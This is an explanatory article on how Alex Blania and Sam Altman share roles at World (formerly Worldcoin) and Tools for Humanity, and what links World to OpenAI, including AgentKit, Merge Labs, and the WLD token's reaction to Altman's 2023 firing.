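# Alex Blania, Sam Altman and the links between World and OpenAI

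## What part does Altman play in World, by Blania's account?

World is an identity and payments project whose founders want to give everyone on Earth a way to prove online that they are human. They launched it as Worldcoin and renamed it in October 2024. Tools for Humanity, a company with offices in San Francisco and Germany, develops it. The company's chief executive is Alex Blania, a German in his early thirties who trained as a physicist. Its chairman and co-founder is Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. AI systems that pass for people are a large part of the case for a project like World, so journalists keep asking about Altman's double role, and Blania gives most of the answers.

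### What Tools for Humanity builds

The Orb is a ball-shaped camera. When someone stands in front of it to enrol, its sensors, including an infrared camera and a thermometer, check for a living human being. It then photographs the irises and converts the picture into an iris code of 12,800 binary digits, according to TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* (May 2025). A phone that unlocks by face compares one face with one stored template, but World has the harder task of comparing each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, to stop people from signing up twice. Blania told an audience at OpenAI in 2023 that faces and fingerprints carry too little information for a comparison on that scale and that irises carry enough.

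An Orb check gives a person a World ID, a credential stored on their phone that shows a website they are a unique human without giving their name. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people prove that they are on the list of enrolled humans without disclosing which entry is theirs. The company splits the iris code into encrypted pieces and stores them on separate servers. TIME found that the pieces stay there even after a user asks for deletion, because otherwise the same person could enrol again. Nearly 18 million people had gone through the check by June 2026, according to *How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026).

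WLD is World's cryptocurrency. Many people who enrol receive some, about $42 worth in May 2025, and investors and staff have allotments too. In the 2025 Bankless podcast interview *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?*, Blania guessed that more than half of those who sign up do so for the tokens.

Two organisations are behind World. Altman chairs Tools for Humanity, a for-profit company that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars from venture investors and was the only maker of Orbs in late 2023. The World Foundation, which the project set up in 2022, is the nonprofit steward of the underlying protocol, as Fortune (2023) reported. Blania told the OpenAI audience that the foundation holds all the intellectual property and that he does not control it.

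### How the partnership began

Altman was the first to have the idea, which was for a new currency. In 2019 he had just left the presidency of Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, and was already working at OpenAI. He wrote up the idea in a paper that Blania remembers as two or three pages long. His partner was Max Novendstern, who had worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater and the money-transfer firm Wave. Both men had full-time jobs and went looking for technical people, and Novendstern emailed Blania.

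Blania was then doing research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and spending his evenings reading the blogs of start-up figures, including Altman's. He drove to San Francisco, talked with Novendstern several times and then met Altman. According to TIME, Altman said he was certain of three things: AI smarter than humans was inevitable, and soon nobody could assume that a person had made what they read, saw or heard online; cryptocurrency and other decentralised technologies would be a massive force for change; and a crypto network needs scale to be worth anything.

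Altman wanted the project to reach scale the way PayPal had. PayPal spent less than $10 million building its app and about $70 million paying users to bring in others. He planned to hand out a new coin instead, which would cost the company nothing and would in theory gain value with each person who joined. Because people might try to claim the coin many times, the project needed proof of personhood, meaning evidence that each account belongs to one real human. Altman first thought of scanning palms, and Blania says the Orb was "the last thing we planned to do".

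Blania's account of Altman's warning about fake content deserves some caution, because it fits the concerns of 2025 so well. Speaking at OpenAI two years earlier, Blania gave two premises for founding World: that advanced AI would create wealth which somebody had to share out, and that decentralised finance could free a great many people if it ever reached them. He mentioned bots later in his answer, as "another kind of application". Schwartz (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman raises $115 million for Worldcoin, the eyeball-scanning crypto project*, likewise wrote that the founders first presented the company as a way to provide universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Altman may well have raised all three ideas over coffee, but the emphasis on telling humans from machines seems to have grown once ChatGPT made the idea easy to explain.

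Blania accepted and left Caltech. He told TIME that most people, including Silicon Valley investors, "told us we were very stupid or crazy or insane."

Published accounts disagree about when the project began and whether Blania was a founder or was hired to run it. In his May 2023 article, Schwartz dated the start to 2019 and counted Blania among the founding members. That November, Schwartz (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman’s role ‘not expected to change’ at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin* that Altman co-founded the project in 2020 and hired Blania as chief executive. Fortune (2024) dated the founding to 2019 and Blania's arrival to 2020. According to the blurb for Bankless' *Worldcoin’s Sam Altman & Alex Blania on Crypto's Most Ambitious Project* (2023), both men founded it in 2020.

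In the Bankless interview, translated in ChainCatcher's *Sam Altman talks about Worldcoin* (2023), Blania said that Altman and Novendstern had been considering the idea for about six months when he joined, and that serious work began in January 2020. So the idea dates from 2019 and the working company from 2020. At OpenAI, Blania added that he "started with tech" and became chief executive later. "Co-founder" is a fair title for him because he was there when the work began, even though the plan was not originally his. Novendstern left in 2021, which made Blania and Altman the project's two public faces.

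### Who does what

Blania worked at a distance from Altman in the first years. He lost his student visa, the US closed its border during the pandemic, and he was stuck in Germany. The company flew people from San Francisco to Erlangen, a small Bavarian town, and built the Orb there. Every Saturday the team took a new version onto the street, and Blania, who calls himself "not the most extroverted person", had to persuade strangers to look at it.

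Blockworks' biography, *Alex Blania*, credits Blania with leading the Orb's development and makes him responsible for strategy and execution. He claims less credit for the Orb's appearance. He told the OpenAI audience that a designer hired by either Altman or Novendstern came up with the idea of an orb "before my time", and that the shiny chrome was not his decision either. This is hard to reconcile with Fortune's account, in which the idea of an orb came after Blania arrived. Perhaps the shape was conceived before the decision to build it. The orb is one of the few product choices that Blania traces even loosely to Altman, and he could not say whether Altman or Novendstern had hired the designer.

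This was Blania's first job. ChainCatcher's *What is inside the sphere?* (2023), a translated profile from the crypto news site CoinDesk, gives the fullest account of how he learned it. Blania says he was a terrible chief executive at first, apart from his technical depth. Altman arranged for someone to meet him every week and tell him what he was getting wrong. One of these coaches, Matt Mochary, had earlier coached Altman himself, and he taught Blania basics such as holding a one-to-one conversation, running a staff meeting and speaking in public. This is the most concrete thing Blania has said about how Altman helped him as a manager.

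Altman described his own part vaguely in May 2023, telling Bankless that he helped wherever Blania needed it and that this varied a great deal. An unnamed source gave Schwartz a more specific description that November, in the days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. The source said Altman gave input on product design, joined all-hands meetings and appeared at public events such as the crypto conference Token2049, but had no "day-to-day role". Someone trying to calm investors that week would have said much the same, and the company's spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's role, so the description needs corroboration.

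Altman promotes World, recruits for it and funds it, but none of this amounts to running the company. He gave the keynote when World launched in the US on 30 April 2025. He also spoke by video link at a privacy conference that year, which Blania attended in person, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trevor Traina, a former US ambassador who is now the company's chief business officer, told Birchall that he had doubted the idea until he had a series of long conversations with Altman. Vance (2024), in *Inside the Worldcoin Orb factory*, called Altman a major financial backer.

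Blania's handling of universal basic income (UBI) is better evidence of who decides. He said in 2023 that experiments with it were "a big part of why Sam started the company in the first place". By 2025 he had, as he told TIME, "made the decision to stop talking" about it at Tools for Humanity. Altman, the chairman, had become less interested by then, so Blania was hardly defying him. Still, Blania, the chief executive, describes the decision as his own. He also speaks to staff as the person in charge. At a meeting in January 2025 he told employees that apart from the company's success "nothing else should matter", and that anyone who felt otherwise did not belong there, as Fortune (2025) reported from a recording that Business Insider had reviewed.

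In his talk at OpenAI and his two Bankless interviews, Blania never mentioned how often he and Altman speak, or which decisions, if any, need Altman's consent as chairman. A chairman normally leads the board, and a board can normally replace the chief executive. Altman could therefore hold considerable power over the company while doing very little in it from week to week. Blania's stories about coaching and advice are not enough to determine how much power Altman has.

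Altman was still chairman in June 2026, when Birchall described him as holding that post while also running OpenAI. He and Blania also co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company, as Sourcery's *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'* noted when introducing Blania.

### "Just because of Sam"

Blania likes to repeat a remark of Altman's from what he thinks was his first interview: "the central failure mode is that no one cares." In 2023 Blania said, "I think at least we solved for that." Much of the attention came from Altman's name, which Blania describes as both a help and a drawback.

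Altman's involvement brought the project unwanted attention early. Bloomberg News revealed it in 2021, months before the founders were ready to talk about it. "We basically got hit in the face really early," Blania told students in Nuremberg. He remembers that the reporter's email arrived at about eleven on a Friday night, when the company was a dozen people in Erlangen, and that everybody then said Sam Altman was launching the project.

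The public launch in July 2023 repeated the experience on a larger scale, with newspapers in many countries running headlines about Sam Altman's new crypto project. Blania told Bankless in 2025 that the coverage had been fairly friendly and had put people in a good mood about the launch. It also attracted regulators. Within two weeks he had heard from nearly every kind he could think of, including privacy authorities in countries where the company did not operate, and only he and his general counsel were available to answer them. He did not blame the regulators. He said it was a privacy regulator's job to take a look after reading in the newspaper about Altman, orbs, eyeballs and crypto.

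He had sounded less patient in April 2024, when he discussed the scrutiny with Bloomberg. "I think it's just because of Sam," he said, according to PYMNTS's *Worldcoin Explores Partnership With OpenAI Amid Regulatory Pressure*. He added that the project got far more attention than others of its size. That March, Spain's data protection agency had ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting data after complaints that it had taken data from minors, told people too little and given them no way to withdraw consent. Portugal's regulator followed with a 90-day halt on much the same grounds. Altman's involvement plausibly explains why regulators looked at the project, but the complaints would have been just as serious with an unknown chairman. Blania also told Bloomberg that the company was making changes to satisfy both regulators, and that it had begun checking identity documents and letting users request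 deletion of their IDs.

The biggest drawback Blania attributes to Altman's involvement is World's late entry into the US market. "Given Sam is a very high profile target," he told TIME, the company chose to let others fight the legal battle over crypto and to enter once it was over. He gave Bankless the same explanation a few months later, citing the stance of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, under the previous administration. He said World would already have reached scale in the US if it had launched there two years earlier. The country had about 200 Orbs in July 2025.

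Blania had explained the wait differently while it was still going on. In a 2024 interview with CNN's Morrow, in *Sam Altman’s lesser-known crypto project wants to scan the world’s eyeballs*, he attributed the company's absence from the US to uncertainty over crypto rules and did not mention Altman. The two explanations are compatible, since unclear rules are more dangerous for a company whose chairman would be an attractive target for legal action. But Blania cited Altman only after President Trump, whom he credits with clearing the way, had relaxed the rules. Unclear rules alone may have been reason enough to wait, and it is unknown how many months Altman's fame added.

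## How are World and OpenAI connected?

Blania argues that as AI gets better at passing for a person, more websites will want proof that their users are human. Economists would call World's product and that of OpenAI, Altman's other company, complements, because wider use of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. This argument doesn't depend on a deal between the companies. If he is right, World gains from every advance at OpenAI, but it gains just as much from advances at Google or Anthropic. Less is documented about what the two organisations have actually done together.

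### Telling people from machines

A website that lets anyone open an account relies on fake posts taking time to write. One person can write only so many fake reviews in a day, and fewer if each needs a convincing reviewer. A language model removes that limit, and reading the posts no longer helps the site's operators tell which accounts are real. They need outside evidence that software can't produce in bulk.

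In late 2023, Blania explained why he had rejected cheaper alternatives to an iris scan at the OpenAI Forum, a series of talks that OpenAI hosts. He said that government identity documents leave out too many people, and that 45% of the world's population has no usable digital identity. He added that crude deepfakes were already defeating some state systems, and that a government might itself attack a global register if enough depended on it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had suggested starting with biometrics and later moving to a system in which people vouch for one another. Blania had discussed this with him for many hours, but expected AI systems to build up reputations so quickly that vouching was "a losing game".

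In Blania's account, AI progress both creates the need for World and rules out the alternatives to the Orb. The second claim looks weaker now, because a company that accepts a World ID based on a selfie evidently doesn't need an iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that by April 2026 people could get a World ID at three levels, with a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan, and each company using it chose which level to require.

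Blania has also become more alarmed over the years. At the Forum, where he was OpenAI's guest, he said of AI, "We don't think about it as a problem," and added that Twitter's bots did not at all outweigh the benefits. In April 2024 he told Bloomberg that the developments he had foreseen had "happened much faster than even we expected", as PYMNTS reported. A year later he told TIME that the internet would change drastically within 12 to 24 months, adding, "So we have to succeed, or I'm not sure what else would happen."

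Enrolment has not matched that urgency. Tools for Humanity wanted 50 million verified people by the end of 2025 but had fewer than 18 million the following June. Torpey (2026) noted in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that WLD had lost about 95% of its peak value by October 2026. If AI progress alone drove demand for World, the project should have done much better since 2023. Businesses do seem more interested than they were. Zoom has adopted World ID to defend against deepfaked callers, and DocuSign has tested it to check who is behind a digital signature.

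Altman dislikes presenting World as a defense against the harms of AI. When TIME's reporter reminded him of his 2019 worry about trust online, he rejected the framing and said he thought more about "what is the good we can create, rather than the bad we can stop?" A few days later, on stage in San Francisco, he said World had come from the need for "authenticating humans in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), which is hard to distinguish from that earlier worry. When the reporter pressed him, he allowed that one could call convincing fake humans a downside of AI, though he would not naturally put it that way. He and Blania seem to agree on the facts, but Altman also sells AI, and TIME suggested that his role at OpenAI may explain his more optimistic tone.

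### Sharing out the gains

The other half of the argument is that if AI does much of the work people now do for wages, income will flow to whoever owns the AI. Sharing that income equally would require a list that includes every human once and no software, and a way to pay each person on it. In 2016 Altman helped fund a study that gave low-income people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month. Researchers can choose and check the recipients in a study, but nobody has a system for doing that with everyone on Earth.

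World would supply the list and the wallets but not the money, as Blania acknowledged at the Forum. A policy adviser from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asked him how a token project would lead to UBI. He answered that a company like OpenAI could decide to share a percentage of its revenue with all World users. "We are not solving UBI in any way or shape," he said. World was already giving users some WLD at regular intervals, and he agreed that larger sums would have to wait for AI to raise productivity.

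Tools for Humanity made the same case in public that year, saying that sharing access to AI, and some of the value AI creates, would play a growing part in "counteracting the concentration of economic power". The plan depends on an AI company choosing to give money away, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has promised to share anything with World's users.

By 2025, Blania had dropped UBI as a theme. He told TIME that year that it was "one potential answer" and that another was giving people access to the latest AI models so that they learn faster and better. Altman had been musing about a similar idea, "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of powerful AI instead of the cash promised in the older plan. He told TIME that he still didn't know the right answer.

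World still has a role after the switch, since rationing access fairly also requires that nobody collect two shares. The switch arguably fits OpenAI's own needs better than UBI did. At the Forum, a questioner speaking for the company said that people abuse free computing power and that being able to tell real users from bots "would be immensely useful to us". OpenAI therefore has a practical reason to want one free allowance per person, whatever it thinks about basic income.

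### Letting agents through

A web that admits only humans would be awkward for OpenAI because it sells AI agents, which take actions online for users. A booking page that blocks all software would also block a paying customer's agent. The founder of an agent company raised this problem with Blania at the Forum, using a food delivery order as an example. Blania replied that everyone would probably have at least one agent and that World did not prevent this. World ID would limit how many agents a person could deploy, and the user would confirm which agent was acting for them. When the founder asked whether shops or users would have to make this work, Blania said, "I don't think any of us knows that yet."

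Tools for Humanity has since built a version of it. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes AgentKit, a set of tools that World released in March 2026. A person first gets a World ID from an Orb and then registers one or more agents under it. When an agent visits a compatible website, it presents a cryptographic proof that a real and unique person is behind it, without revealing who.

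AgentKit works alongside x402, a payments protocol for agents that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The Paypers reported that a website already charging agents small fees through x402 can also ask for proof that a human is behind them, either in addition to the fee or instead of it. A fee slows spammers down, but a rich spammer can pay it a thousand times. AgentKit lets the site see that a thousand agents all belong to one person and treat them accordingly. World's usual cautionary example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where 1.6 million agents registered within days and nobody could say how many people were behind them.

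By June 2026 World had opened AgentKit to individuals and tested it by giving away 500 hats, one per verified human. Unchained reported that the agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, and that nobody got an extra hat by running extra agents. This is reasonable evidence that the cap works when nobody is trying very hard to beat it, but a free hat gave people little reason to try. Blania said in 2023 that he expected attacks on the Orb to become more sophisticated as more money came to depend on it.

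Tiago Sada, the chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, compares delegation to giving someone power of attorney. A delegated World ID proves to a website only that an enrolled human is behind the agent, not that this person wrote or even read the agent's messages. TIME made the same point about ordinary accounts, noting that a site full of verified humans could still be full of AI-generated text because the check applies to the account and not to its posts. World is also working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to confirm that a human approved a particular action. A bank would learn more from that confirmation than from a World ID alone, but it still would not know who wrote a message.

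At the Forum, a member of OpenAI's policy staff asked Blania what would stop people from lending their World ID to somebody else. He said that the phone would check the user's face against a template stored on it, that an attacker could get around this with software imitating a phone, and that people might have to renew their ID about once a year. Delegation makes lending harder to prevent, because an AgentKit user links an agent by generating an API key, a string of characters that software presents as a password. The key is easy to copy, and presumably someone could rent theirs out. The cap would still help somewhat, since a person who wanted a thousand hats would have to find and pay a thousand verified humans.

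*World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 World announced a set of products for banks, including verification of AI agents. World named no bank as a customer. AgentKit works with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as well as Anthropic's Claude Code and several others. This compatibility doesn't require OpenAI's participation, and neither World nor OpenAI has announced any.

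### Late 2023: the OpenAI Forum (done)

Blania's appearance at the Forum is the earliest well-documented contact between the two organisations. He spoke with Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, at the Forum's last in-person event of the year. There were Orbs outside the room, and Brundage said he hoped the conversation would help people decide whether to use them afterwards. OpenAI's published transcript gives no exact date, but Blania mentioned the three months since World's July launch and updates coming in November, so the talk probably took place in October, before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

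Brundage asked about a possible partnership "between our companies", and Blania listed four areas: policy research on proof of personhood; experiments in democratic governance of AI, in which World could make sure that each person voted only once; trials of UBI; and identity verification inside OpenAI's own services, "if that turns out to be a problem". The two men had discussed the fourth area the day before.

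Only the last item would have made OpenAI a customer, and it came up almost as an afterthought. The exchange is good evidence that people at the two organisations were talking regularly and in some detail. Blania said they had discussed the governance of AI "many times before", but nobody on stage described an agreement.

### April 2024: partnership talks (discussed)

Six months later Blania went a little further. When Bloomberg asked about OpenAI, he said, "There's some natural things in how we might and will work together," then added that there was nothing "that we're ready to announce yet" (relayed in Rowe, 2024, *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin eyeing partnerships with PayPal and OpenAI*). The phrase "might and will" makes it hard to know whether he was describing a negotiation or a hope. A spokesperson for Tools for Humanity had nothing to add, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Rowe.

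In the same interview, he described his contacts with PayPal as "conversations" without concrete results, so he may have just been mentioning every large company he had spoken to. Nothing visible came of the OpenAI talks. Bankless' *How World Could Supercharge OpenAI’s Social Ambitions* noted that neither side had formally announced anything since. Axios' list of the partners World presented in April 2026 included Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and the investment firm VanEck, but not OpenAI.

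### January 2026: OpenAI invests in Merge Labs (done)

The firmest financial link between World and OpenAI is through another company, Merge Labs. It is developing a brain-computer interface, a device that lets people control computers with their thoughts, and hopes to use ultrasound and avoid invasive brain surgery. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was joining Merge Labs' seed round, the first large sale of shares to investors. OpenAI also said it would work with the company on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools", meaning large AI models for research.

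OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) names six co-founders. Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman are researchers. The others are Blania, Altman "in a personal capacity" and Sandro Herbig, who leads product and engineering at Tools for Humanity, the company behind World. All three hold senior posts at that company, although OpenAI introduced them only as technology entrepreneurs. Blania and Herbig have said they will keep their jobs there, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the co-founders also sit on Merge Labs' board, as AI News reported.

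Bloomberg put the Merge Labs round at $252 million and a TechCrunch source put it at $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Both figures cover the whole round, which reportedly also included the investment firm Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell. Gülen's *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (2026) reported that OpenAI put in more than any other investor and that the deal valued Merge Labs at $850 million. OpenAI has not said how much it paid. Headlines that attribute the full $250 million to OpenAI are therefore wrong, or at least unsupported.

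This deal gives OpenAI part of a company that World's chief executive, Alex Blania, co-founded and helps to direct, but it doesn't give OpenAI any part of World. Blania now has a business relationship with OpenAI that doesn't depend on anything World sells. He apparently had no such relationship in 2023.

### January 2026: a social network for humans (only reported)

Later that month Forbes reported that OpenAI was developing a social network and might use biometrics to keep bots out. In the Forbes text carried by The News, unnamed sources said the team of fewer than ten people had considered requiring proof of personhood through Apple's Face ID or World's Orb. World did not immediately respond to The Block's request for comment, according to *OpenAI social network could tap World's eyeball-scanning Orbs*. In March Snow still described the network as something OpenAI was considering.

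Face ID could show OpenAI that a person is present, but not whether that person has opened other accounts on other phones. An Orb check is meant to rule out such duplicates, but relatively few people have had one, while hundreds of millions of iPhones have Face ID. A small team that mostly wanted to keep out automated accounts could sensibly choose Face ID.

WLD rose 27% that week, Biometric Update noted, although the report had confirmed no formal collaboration. The rise shows how much some buyers of the token hope for a deal with OpenAI, but it is not evidence that one exists.

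### Ownership, contracts and data

There is no public evidence that OpenAI owns shares in Tools for Humanity or holds WLD. The overlap in ownership is through individuals. According to TIME, Altman and Blania are among the backers and staff who share a quarter of all WLD. The investors that TIME and Torpey name include Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz, Pantera Capital and Bain Capital's crypto arm, but not OpenAI.

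No contract between OpenAI and either Tools for Humanity or the World Foundation is publicly known. Neither side has announced a way to log in to ChatGPT with a World ID, and the Codex support in AgentKit is the nearest thing to a product connection.

No one has shown that data passes from World to OpenAI. Even if OpenAI adopted World ID, it would not receive anyone's iris code under the system's design. Sada told Fortune that people don't have to hand their photos to Altman or anyone at World, and he pointed to the project's open-source code. That is the company's own assurance, and published code alone can't prove what every Orb and server is running. Blania conceded part of this at the Forum when he said World would need outside firms to go around inspecting Orbs.

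OpenAI itself may provide better evidence about contracts. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the process to bring closer scrutiny of its related-party transactions, or deals with insiders or with companies in which they have a stake. US rules require a company to disclose significant deals of this kind before it sells shares to the public. Those disclosures are likely to cover Merge Labs, and would probably cover any sizeable contract with Tools for Humanity. However, Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that Altman said in September that the window for a listing had moved to 2027. The details may therefore stay confidential until then.

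## What did Altman's firing from OpenAI in November 2023 mean for World?

For a few days in November 2023, Altman was chairman of Tools for Humanity but no longer ran OpenAI. WLD's price swung sharply, while Tools for Humanity, as far as journalists could find out, carried on as before. This gave outsiders a rare look at World with his two jobs separated, but the period was too short to prove much.

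### The firing and the return

At about 3 p.m. New York time on Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board announced that it had fired Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Staff protested, and over the weekend the board considered taking Altman back. Weiss (2023) recounted in *Worldcoin’s price seesaws as saga of former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that by Monday morning the board had instead chosen Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company, and Microsoft had announced that Altman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return.

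OpenAI's board had no authority over Altman's post at World, because Tools for Humanity was a separate company. The board could perhaps have asked him to give up outside roles as a condition of his return, but nobody has reported that it did. He was still chairman on 6 December, according to *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization* (Schwartz, 2023).

The Microsoft job might have caused World more trouble than the firing, because large employers often restrict what senior staff do elsewhere. Altman never took the job, so Microsoft never had to decide whether he could stay on as World's chairman.

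### What World and its investors said

A spokesperson for Tools for Humanity declined to comment when Schwartz asked about Altman's role for his Fortune article of Tuesday 21 November. The unnamed source who described Altman's duties to Schwartz also told him that the role was "not expected to change" and praised Altman's "consistent and valuable level of engagement". The prediction proved right, but the article appeared around midday, when Altman was still due to join Microsoft, and the source didn't explain who expected no change or whether anyone had discussed one.

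Two major venture investors told Schwartz that Tools for Humanity had not contacted them about Altman. He took this as a sign of business as usual, which is reasonable, since a company about to lose its chairman would normally warn its biggest backers. But the company may have had nothing to tell them yet, because only four days had passed, two of them a weekend, and Altman's own plans kept changing.

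David Pakman, a managing partner at the crypto investment firm CoinFund, was the only investor Schwartz quoted by name. He called Altman a "critical piece" in World's development, said he was glad Altman would continue, and judged him "largely untarnished" so far. Pakman also argued that the sudden crisis at OpenAI, a company reportedly worth about $80 billion, showed why the world needs decentralised platforms like World.

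Those two opinions are in tension. A decentralised platform is appealing because it keeps working whoever leaves, and if Altman was critical to World, then World had not reached that point. Pakman may have meant that the project needed Altman while it was being built but would not need him later. Still, in November 2023 Pakman, an investor who admired the project, thought Altman's continued presence mattered enough to be relieved about it.

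### No known comment from Blania

No on-record comment by Blania about the firing has come to light. The reassurance in Fortune came from the unnamed source, whom Schwartz's article does not identify as Blania.

Blania had opportunities to comment on the firing. Schwartz interviewed him about two weeks after Altman's return, for the December article on World's plan to decentralise, but quoted nothing from him about OpenAI's board. The following summer Blania talked at length to Bloomberg about his childhood, the Orb and the regulators. That profile, available in translation as *Bloomberg Decodes the Worldcoin Orb Factory* (Vance, 2024), contains nothing from him on the firing either, and Altman declined to be interviewed for it. An interviewer may not have asked about the firing, or may have left out a dull answer.

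Blania may also have mentioned the subject on X or on stage. His fireside chat at a StrictlyVC event in San Francisco, which the podcast Chain Reaction released as *Worldcoin is going on a race to billions of users*, is worth checking. According to the episode summary, he had been involved with the company for more than four years, so the conversation probably took place after the firing.

Blania had sensible reasons to keep quiet that week. Altman, his chairman, was negotiating his own future with two other companies, and the price of WLD, a publicly traded token, was moving with each new headline. Supporting Altman loudly would have drawn World into OpenAI's dispute, and any hint of distance would have alarmed people who held WLD because of him. But it is a guess that these were Blania's motives, and his silence doesn't show whether he was confident or worried.

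### What WLD's price shows

Traders reacted within hours. Weiss took the first four prices below from CoinGecko, a site that tracks cryptocurrency prices, and Schwartz reported the last.

| When | Price of WLD | News about Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, before the announcement | about $2.04 | Still running OpenAI |
| Low after the announcement | $1.84 | Fired |
| Sunday's high | $2.54 | Board considers taking him back |
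| Monday morning | $2.29 | Board chooses Shear; Microsoft offers Altman a job |
| Tuesday, around midday | about $2.40 | Still out of OpenAI |

News reports gave different figures for the first fall. Weiss's prices imply a drop of just under 10%, and DL News reported a fall of as much as 10%. CoinDesk's *OpenAI Ousts Sam Altman From CEO and Board Roles; Worldcoin Drops 12%* put it at 12% "in the immediate aftermath", but gave no prices or times for that figure.

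The two accounts differ by only a few cents. A 12% fall from $2.04 would have taken WLD to about $1.80, four cents below the low of $1.84 that Weiss reported. A fall from $2.09 to $1.84 would also be about 12%. CoinDesk may have started measuring when the price was slightly higher, or used an exchange where WLD briefly fell further, since prices vary slightly between exchanges.

Weiss measured the weekend's rise of almost 40% from the bottom of Friday's fall, but Sunday's high was only about 25% above the price before the firing. Someone who held WLD from Friday lunchtime to Tuesday lunchtime would have gained roughly 18%, although Altman still had no job at OpenAI by then.

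That gain is hard to explain if traders thought World would suffer without Altman at OpenAI. They may have expected him to return, or thought he would have more time for World if he didn't. The publicity may have attracted people who had never heard of WLD, or cryptocurrencies in general may have been rising. The five prices aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The price moves are decent evidence that traders connected the token with Altman. WLD fell when he lost his job, rose when he seemed likely to get it back, and fell again when the board chose someone else. One match could easily be a coincidence, but three within four days are harder to dismiss, even though journalists tend to find a headline to fit every price move. Some traders also said so. "I trade WLD just because Sam Altman and OpenAI," one wrote on World's Discord server, a group chat for its users, adding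 that there was no other reason. Another asked how the project would continue.

The prices are much weaker evidence about the company. WLD is not a share in Tools for Humanity, and its price depends on what the next buyer will pay. Traders may misunderstand how World works, or they may know that Altman's job makes little difference to the Orb and still expect others to sell. Better evidence that World depended on Altman would be engineers leaving, partners cancelling or fewer people coming to be scanned. Schwartz reported none of these, but he was writing only four days after the firing. He noted that World's app had reached 4 million users in early November, before the firing.

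The price has also risen on AI news that had little to do with Altman's job security. It reached a record in February 2024, three months after his return. Schwartz (2024), in *The crypto token for Sam Altman’s eyeball-scanning startup Worldcoin*, attributed the record to general excitement about AI. People who wanted to bet on AI with cryptocurrency could buy WLD, whatever they thought of Altman. Some of the movement in November 2023 may therefore have reflected fears for OpenAI, then the best-known AI company, and hopes that it would survive.

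Altman's reputation suffered again in April 2026, when The New Yorker published a long investigation accusing him of systematic deception. WLD fell 2.9% to about 24 cents, Okoth (2026) reported for the crypto news site BeInCrypto. The token had lost more than 10% over the previous seven days, so this fall was not unusual. Traders may have come to care less about Altman, but it seems enough to suppose that they saw a critical article as a much smaller threat than his firing.

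### Did World play a part in the board's decision?

No available source shows that World played a part in Altman's firing. Weiss mentioned World the following Monday, when the board had explained almost nothing and, as he wrote, "theories abound". One theory was that the directors objected to Altman's many side projects, of which World was the most prominent. Weiss presented this as speculation and offered no evidence for it.

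Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, gave her reasons in May 2024 on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said he had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. As examples, she said the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, Altman misinformed them about safety processes, and he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Two executives had also told the board they couldn't trust him. World was not among her examples, although she said she could not share all of them.

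One of her complaints did concern an outside interest. She said Altman "didn't inform the board that he owned the OpenAI startup fund" while repeatedly presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. The fund carries OpenAI's name and invests in young AI companies. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, puts the fund's size at $175 million and says the directors were surprised to learn who owned it. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. OpenAI later said that putting it in his name had been the quickest way to get started and was always meant to be temporary. He gave up ownership in spring 2024.

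Even if Altman earned nothing from the fund, the directors had good reason to want to know about it, because a board can ask a chief executive to stay out of a decision only if it knows about the interest that might sway him. The same applies to any dealings between OpenAI and World, so Toner's statement is relevant to how much one can rely on Altman's disclosures.

The firing doesn't show that Altman hid anything about World. The press had linked him to the project since 2021, and OpenAI had hosted Blania, probably only weeks before the firing, so the directors almost certainly knew Altman was involved. How much he told them about the size of his stake, or about any talks between World and OpenAI, is not public.

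Altman's side disputes Toner's account of the firing. Bret Taylor, who became chairman of OpenAI's board after Altman's return, told the programme that a review by the law firm WilmerHale found the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. This doesn't directly address a complaint about what Altman told his directors, and OpenAI has published only a summary of the review.

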